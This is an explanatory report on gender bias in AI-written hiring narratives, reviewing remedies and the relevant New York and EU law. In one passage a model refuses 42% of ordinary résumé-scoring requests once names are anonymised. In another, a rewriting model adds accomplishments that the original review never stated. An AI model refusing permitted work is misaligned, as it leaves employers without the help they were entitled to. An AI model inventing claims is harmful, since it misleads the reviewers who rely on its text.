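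A narrative also has no visible margin of error. A model's wording varies from one run to the next, but the reviewer sees only one version and cannot tell how easily it might have been different. A bare score of "8" doesn't show its uncertainty either, so prose has this advantage only over scores that come with a range. Chen and colleagues considered whether seeing a model's working, which often includes doubts and self-corrections, would help people judge when to distrust it, but people agreed with the model more when they saw its working. Nobody seems to have compared a narrative with a score that displays its margin of error.

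Prose could also have less influence than a number, because a reader can check a statement against the file but can do little with a number except accept or reject it. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study of innovation proposals, offers some support. It tracked evaluators' mouse movements as a sign of how closely they were reading. On objective criteria, evaluators who engaged more with the AI's reasons for rejection overruled it more often, especially when they had a written rationale. On subjective criteria, closer engagement went with more agreement, particularly when the AI gave no rationale.

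Evaluators who already doubted the AI may have read more closely, so this pattern does not prove that reading caused evaluators to overrule it. Recruiters in Surati and colleagues' interviews and in Aka and colleagues' experiments also rarely checked the transcripts available to them. Even a careful check might miss biased wording, because such wording often contains no error, as with R.'s two descriptions.

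Finally, readers may discount praise they think a machine wrote. Several recruiters told Surati and colleagues that they distrust applications that seem too polished or match the job advert too well. One called bold type in a résumé a "yellow flag", and others said they had gone back to relying on gut instinct. But the recruiters were talking about text from applicants, who have a motive to exaggerate. They were much less suspicious of summaries from their own tools.

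A reviewer who discounts every AI-written narrative by the same amount still ranks a candidate described with "drove" above one described with "helped". Discounting would reduce the effect of biased wording only if the reviewer discounted the more forceful narrative more, which is difficult for someone who sees only one description of each candidate.

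## Tests of ways to reduce the bias

An employer can try to reduce bias in a narrative while the model is writing it, after it is written but before anyone reads it, or while a reviewer is reading it. Researchers have run most trials at the writing stage, where they can measure the result without recruiting readers.

### Telling the model to be fair

The simplest remedy is to tell the model in the prompt to ignore gender. Carlos Carrasco Farré told SMC España that, in his experience, many companies rely on such instructions. The Bocconi team tested such an instruction in their study of résumés for 98 occupations. Bot Mutiny reports that asking for gender neutrality left much of the bias in place, while Carrasco Farré says it did almost nothing to reduce it.

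Asking the models to favour women overcorrected scores by more than 20%, although women had trailed men by only about 2.7% in the most male-dominated occupations. Such an instruction also cannot suit every job, because women already scored higher than men in occupations that mostly employ women.

Supplying the applicant's education and experience reduced the biased wording more, probably because the models had less to invent. It did not remove the scoring bias, so an employer would have to address that separately.

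In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested a more forceful instruction, which told models in Japanese to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. They converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format and had five models score each one under 12 men's and 12 women's names. Without the instruction, résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a 10-point scale than those with men's names. With it, the gap fell only to 0.14 points.

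That small drop could be due to chance, but the margin of error also allows for a reduction of up to about two-fifths. The gap narrowed for GPT-4o but widened for Llama 3.3. Hoffstedde and colleagues tested only one instruction. They cite research in which minor changes to a prompt reversed the direction of a bias, so another wording might work better or worse.

Their trial measured only the scores the models gave. The models also had to explain every score by citing the candidate's work history, but the study does not analyse the wording of those explanations.

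### Rewriting only the communal sentences

Wan and Chang tested a remedy that acts directly on the prose. It has four steps:

1. The model writes a text in the usual way.
2. The BERT classifier labels each sentence agentic or communal.
3. The model receives the communal sentences with an instruction to make them more agentic.
4. The new sentences replace the old ones, and the rest of the text stays the same.

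The researchers compared this with adding a fairness instruction to the prompt. GPT-3.5, Mistral and Llama 3 each wrote biographies, professor reviews and reference letters, with 96 prompts for each type of text. They then averaged the differences in agentic wording by gender, by race and by the two combined.

Rewriting produced the lowest overall bias in five of the nine combinations, and the fairness instruction did so in two. In the other two, the untouched texts were the least biased. Compared with the untouched texts, the instruction increased bias in four combinations and rewriting increased it in three.

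Rewriting worked best on reference letters, where it reduced overall bias for all three models. The table shows the approximate gender difference in agentic-communal ratio gaps for these letters. Wan and Chang report variances, so each difference is calculated as the square root of twice the variance, the formula for two groups. The figures show the size of each difference but not which gender it favours.

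| Model | Untouched letters | Fairness instruction | Selective rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.1 points | 2.5 points | 5.2 points |
| Mistral | 8.8 points | 13.4 points | 7.9 points |
| Llama 3 | 6.6 points | 7.4 points | 1.8 points |

The instruction narrowed GPT-3.5's gender gap the most, but it also nearly quadrupled the variance between racial groups in the same letters, which a check for gender bias alone would have missed.

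The samples were small, with 96 prompts spread over eight combinations of race and gender, or about 12 texts for each. Before rewriting, the gender gap in Mistral's professor reviews was about 0.3 points in the sample of 96 but about 8 points in the full set of 600. After rewriting, the gap was also about 8 points. Rewriting therefore appears to have created a large gap if the comparison is with the 96 originals, but to have changed nothing if it is with the full set.

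Wan and Chang suggest that groups already described as more agentic may gain more from rewriting, but their breakdown of Mistral's reviews does not clearly support this. The share of agentic sentences rose by 27 percentage points for Black men and 24 for Hispanic women, but by 17 for white men and 13 for Black women. With so few texts in each group, chance could explain much of these differences.

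The trial also used the same classifier to choose which sentences to rewrite and to measure the result. A model could learn to improve its classifier scores without changing a reader's impression of the candidate. An independent classifier would be a better test, and human readers would be better still.

Rewriting can also add claims. In the researchers' example, a review of an accounting professor called Carmen, praise for going "out of her way" to help students keep up became praise for "implementing effective teaching strategies", which the original had not mentioned. Her "unique perspective" became "unique and strategic". The model changed four of the nine sentences in this way, but the classifier's count of agentic sentences rose only from four to five.

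Carmen was fictional, so there was no record to check the new claims against. In a real reference, such claims could be false. A safer version would give the model the candidate's file along with each communal sentence and reject any rewrite that the file does not support.

### Removing names before reading or before writing

Employers can also remove a candidate's name before a human or machine evaluator reads the file. Hoffstedde and colleagues used a program to replace every name with a tag. This removed nearly all of women's scoring advantage.

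The design guaranteed that result. The two versions of each résumé differed only in having a man's or a woman's name, so removing the name made the two requests identical. (The models still scored them differently 17% of the time, because their output varied at random.) The trial therefore could not show what happens when a model has already described a man and a woman in different words.

In that case, removing the name leaves much of the evidence of gender in place. The classifier in the Bocconi study identified gender correctly 81% of the time from wording alone. The wording can also affect a reader who doesn't guess the candidate's gender, because someone who prefers "drove" to "helped" will prefer it in an anonymous file too. In the earlier invented example, a woman lost 2 points because of the label on her résumé and 3 because of its wording, so hiding her gender from the evaluator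 would recover only 2 of the 5 points.

Facts can reveal identity as well. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite research in which hobbies and languages still biased hiring models after names were removed.

Removing the name before the model writes anything should work better. A recruiter could give the model a record that refers to the candidate as "R." and "they", then add the real name to the finished summary. If Hannah and Eric had identical records, their prompts would also be identical, and any difference between their summaries would be random. This would not correct bias already in the record, such as a manager's notes that call Hannah "supportive" and Eric "decisive" for the same work. Nobody appears to have tested this method on references or performance reviews.

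Anonymous records can also cause practical problems. GPT-4o refused 42% of Hoffstedde and colleagues' requests when the tag replaced the name, so the researchers had to leave that model out of this part of the analysis. An employer should check how its own model handles a placeholder, and whether it refuses requests about some kinds of candidate more often than others.

### Forms and summaries tied to evidence

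A fixed form gives the writer fewer choices. Instead of writing a paragraph about R., the writer could answer questions about who was responsible for switching the warehouses to the new stock system, when the work finished and how many people R. trained. The questions would be the same for every project engineer, so a writer could not give one candidate's results and another's personality. A form also exposes omissions, which word counts miss, because an unanswered question leaves a blank.

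A form would help more if its questions were specific. Another person can check the answer to "Name a decision this person made and its result," but "Rate this person's leadership" leaves as much room for stereotypes as a paragraph does.

Some professions already use structured references. Emergency medicine departments in the United States, for example, use a standardised letter that compares an applicant with others and includes a short narrative, which can still contain biased wording.

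An evidence-linked summary keeps the prose but attaches each statement to a passage in the résumé or interview. This should make invented details easier to catch, but it will not expose every slanted verb, because the evidence about the warehouse project would support both "drove" and "helped". A checker would also have to ask whether the sentence understates the evidence. If the project file lists R. as the person in charge, the checker should reject "helped" even though it is not false.

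The links help only if someone follows them, and recruiters in the micro1 experiments rarely did. No trial seems to have given reviewers AI-written forms and AI-written paragraphs about the same candidates.

### Changing how people read and write

An employer can ask reviewers to explain their ratings. *The Emergence and Reduction of Bias in Letters of Recommendation* (Morgan, Elder and King, 2013) examined this approach to reducing racial bias in how people evaluate letters. Having to give reasons may stop a reviewer from relying on a first impression. It is less clearly useful when the letter itself is biased, because a reviewer can justify a low rating by quoting the letter's hedges. The employer could be stricter and ask reviewers to cite the candidate's work rather than the referee's adjectives.

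Committees could also read a candidate's work before the letter, so that the letter does not shape how they judge the work. The evidence on order is indirect. Many of Chen and colleagues' participants followed the AI even after making their own decision. Jobindex's recruiters, however, produced their fairest lists when they saw the program's suggestions first. Neither study compared the two orders or used letters.

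Reviewers who are warned about biased wording must still decide how much to adjust for it, and no real committee has the numbers needed to work that out. In the earlier example, the committee that penalised doubt raisers interviewed 54% of women and 56% of men. If it ignored every doubt raiser in women's letters, it would interview 60% of women, the same rate as for letters without doubt raisers, and women would be 4 points ahead of men instead of 2 behind. To equalise the rates, it would have to interview about 47% of the women whose letters contained doubt raisers, up from 40%.

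A warning that applies to everyone avoids this problem. Reviewers could disregard unsupported hedges in any letter, but they would lose information whenever a referee had a good reason to hedge.

Correcting referees' beliefs could reduce bias before a letter reaches a reviewer. In the online experiment by Hochleitner and colleagues, guesses about what recruiters wanted accounted for more than half the gap in ability letters among referees with stereotyped views. Telling referees that recruiters prefer praise for talent in both men and women might close that part of the gap. But the researchers did not give this information to a random group of referees, so the estimate holds only if the guesses caused the choices.

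These measures remain largely untested on AI-written narratives. A general warning would probably not be enough, since people in the experiments followed AI advice they thought was poor and overlooked an AI assistant's stereotypes. Showing reviewers a second version of the narrative, written from the same facts under a different name, might work better because they could see the difference in wording.

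### What the law requires auditors to measure

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires an annual independent bias audit of some hiring and promotion tools. The law covers tools that produce "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, if an employer uses that output to substantially assist or replace human judgement.

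Under the city's rules, a tool "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions. A manager who considers an AI-written summary alongside a résumé and an interview could easily meet none of these conditions.

It is hard to say whether the law covers prose without a score, even when the manager relies on it heavily. The rules list scores, tags, rankings and recommendations as forms of simplified output, and exclude tools that merely transcribe or translate. A summary that ends by recommending an interview probably counts, while one that only describes R.'s work probably does not. A summary that calls R. "a natural leader" is less clear, because the rules' examples of a tag include assigning a skill or trait to a candidate.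 The law would normally not cover a reference drafted by a professor outside the company, because the employer did not use the tool.

Even when the law applies, the audit compares rates between groups and does not examine wording. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share selected from each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get that group's impact ratio.

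Suppose a tool writes a score and a paragraph for 100 men and 100 women, and gives the two groups exactly the same scores. Half of each group is above the median:

- men's scoring rate: 50%
- women's scoring rate: 50%
- women's impact ratio: 50 ÷ 50 = 1.00

The scores look perfectly balanced. But 60 of the men and only 40 of the women have a forceful paragraph, and the others have a gentle one. If managers interview 60% of candidates with a forceful paragraph and 40% of those with a gentle one, the outcomes are:

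- men interviewed: 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52%
- women interviewed: 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 40% = 48%

An audit of the interviews would find an impact ratio of 48 ÷ 52 = 0.92. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, but American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. An employer using that threshold would see no cause for concern at either stage. Detecting the problem requires a name-swap audit of the paragraphs, then a test of how managers respond to them.

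Carrasco Farré argues that audits should examine each occupation separately, because a system that disadvantages women in some jobs and men in others can still pass when results are averaged across jobs. The city's rules do not require a separate ratio for each occupation.

Whether a tool produces a score matters less under the European Union's AI Act, which classifies AI systems intended for recruitment and selection as high-risk, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. It also covers systems for deciding promotions and evaluating performance. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people. A tool that writes an assessment of someone's performance at work would be hard to fit within that exemption.

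Those duties do not yet apply to hiring systems. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for hiring systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

From then on, providers will have to manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep records and design their systems so that people can oversee them. Under the Act, the people overseeing a system should also be aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. But the Act does not prescribe a test of narrative wording or an equivalent of New York's impact ratio. A provider could take these general duties as a reason to audit the narratives its system writes, or could concentrate on scores because they are easier to document.

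### Would fairer wording hide real differences?

If a developer makes every narrative equally agentic, readers can no longer tell candidates who led projects from those who helped with them. Selective rewriting carries this risk because it changes communal sentences whether or not they are accurate. In Mistral's professor reviews, it raised the average share of agentic sentences from about 42% to 61%.

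Such editing could remove much of the information a word carries. Suppose a model writes "led" for 80% of candidates who led a project and 20% of those who assisted. Seeing "led" then multiplies the odds that a candidate was in charge by 80 ÷ 20 = 4. If an editing tool changes half of the remaining descriptions to "led", regardless of the candidate's role, the shares rise to 90% and 60%, and the word multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

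Communal wording can also be the most accurate praise. A department looking for someone to supervise struggling students would want to know that Carmen goes out of her way to help them, but this is less clear in the rewritten version.

Equal treatment can flatten narratives in another way. When Hossain and colleagues had a model write career essays from a neutral prompt, it recommended typically male jobs to 67.5% of the men and 67.5% of the women, and hardly ever recommended typically female ones. The researchers call this a male default that flattens bias without removing it. The identical rates would pass a name-swap audit, since the men and women had the same biographies. But a comparison by gender cannot show whether the jobs suited the people in those biographies.

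The objection is therefore strong against using the same wording for every candidate, but much weaker against using the same wording for the same facts. Rozado's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* similarly distinguishes fairness to individuals from fairness across groups. If Hannah and Eric both ran the warehouse project, both summaries should use "drove". If Hannah ran it and Eric assisted, the summaries should differ, and swapping their roles should reverse the difference.

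Developers can test a remedy by swapping names while keeping the facts fixed, which should hardly change the wording. They can then keep the name fixed and change the candidate's role from leading to assisting, which should change the wording clearly. A remedy that passes the first test but fails the second has removed information that reviewers need along with the bias. Wan and Chang's trial measured only differences between groups, so it does not show how much accurate detail their rewriting preserved.
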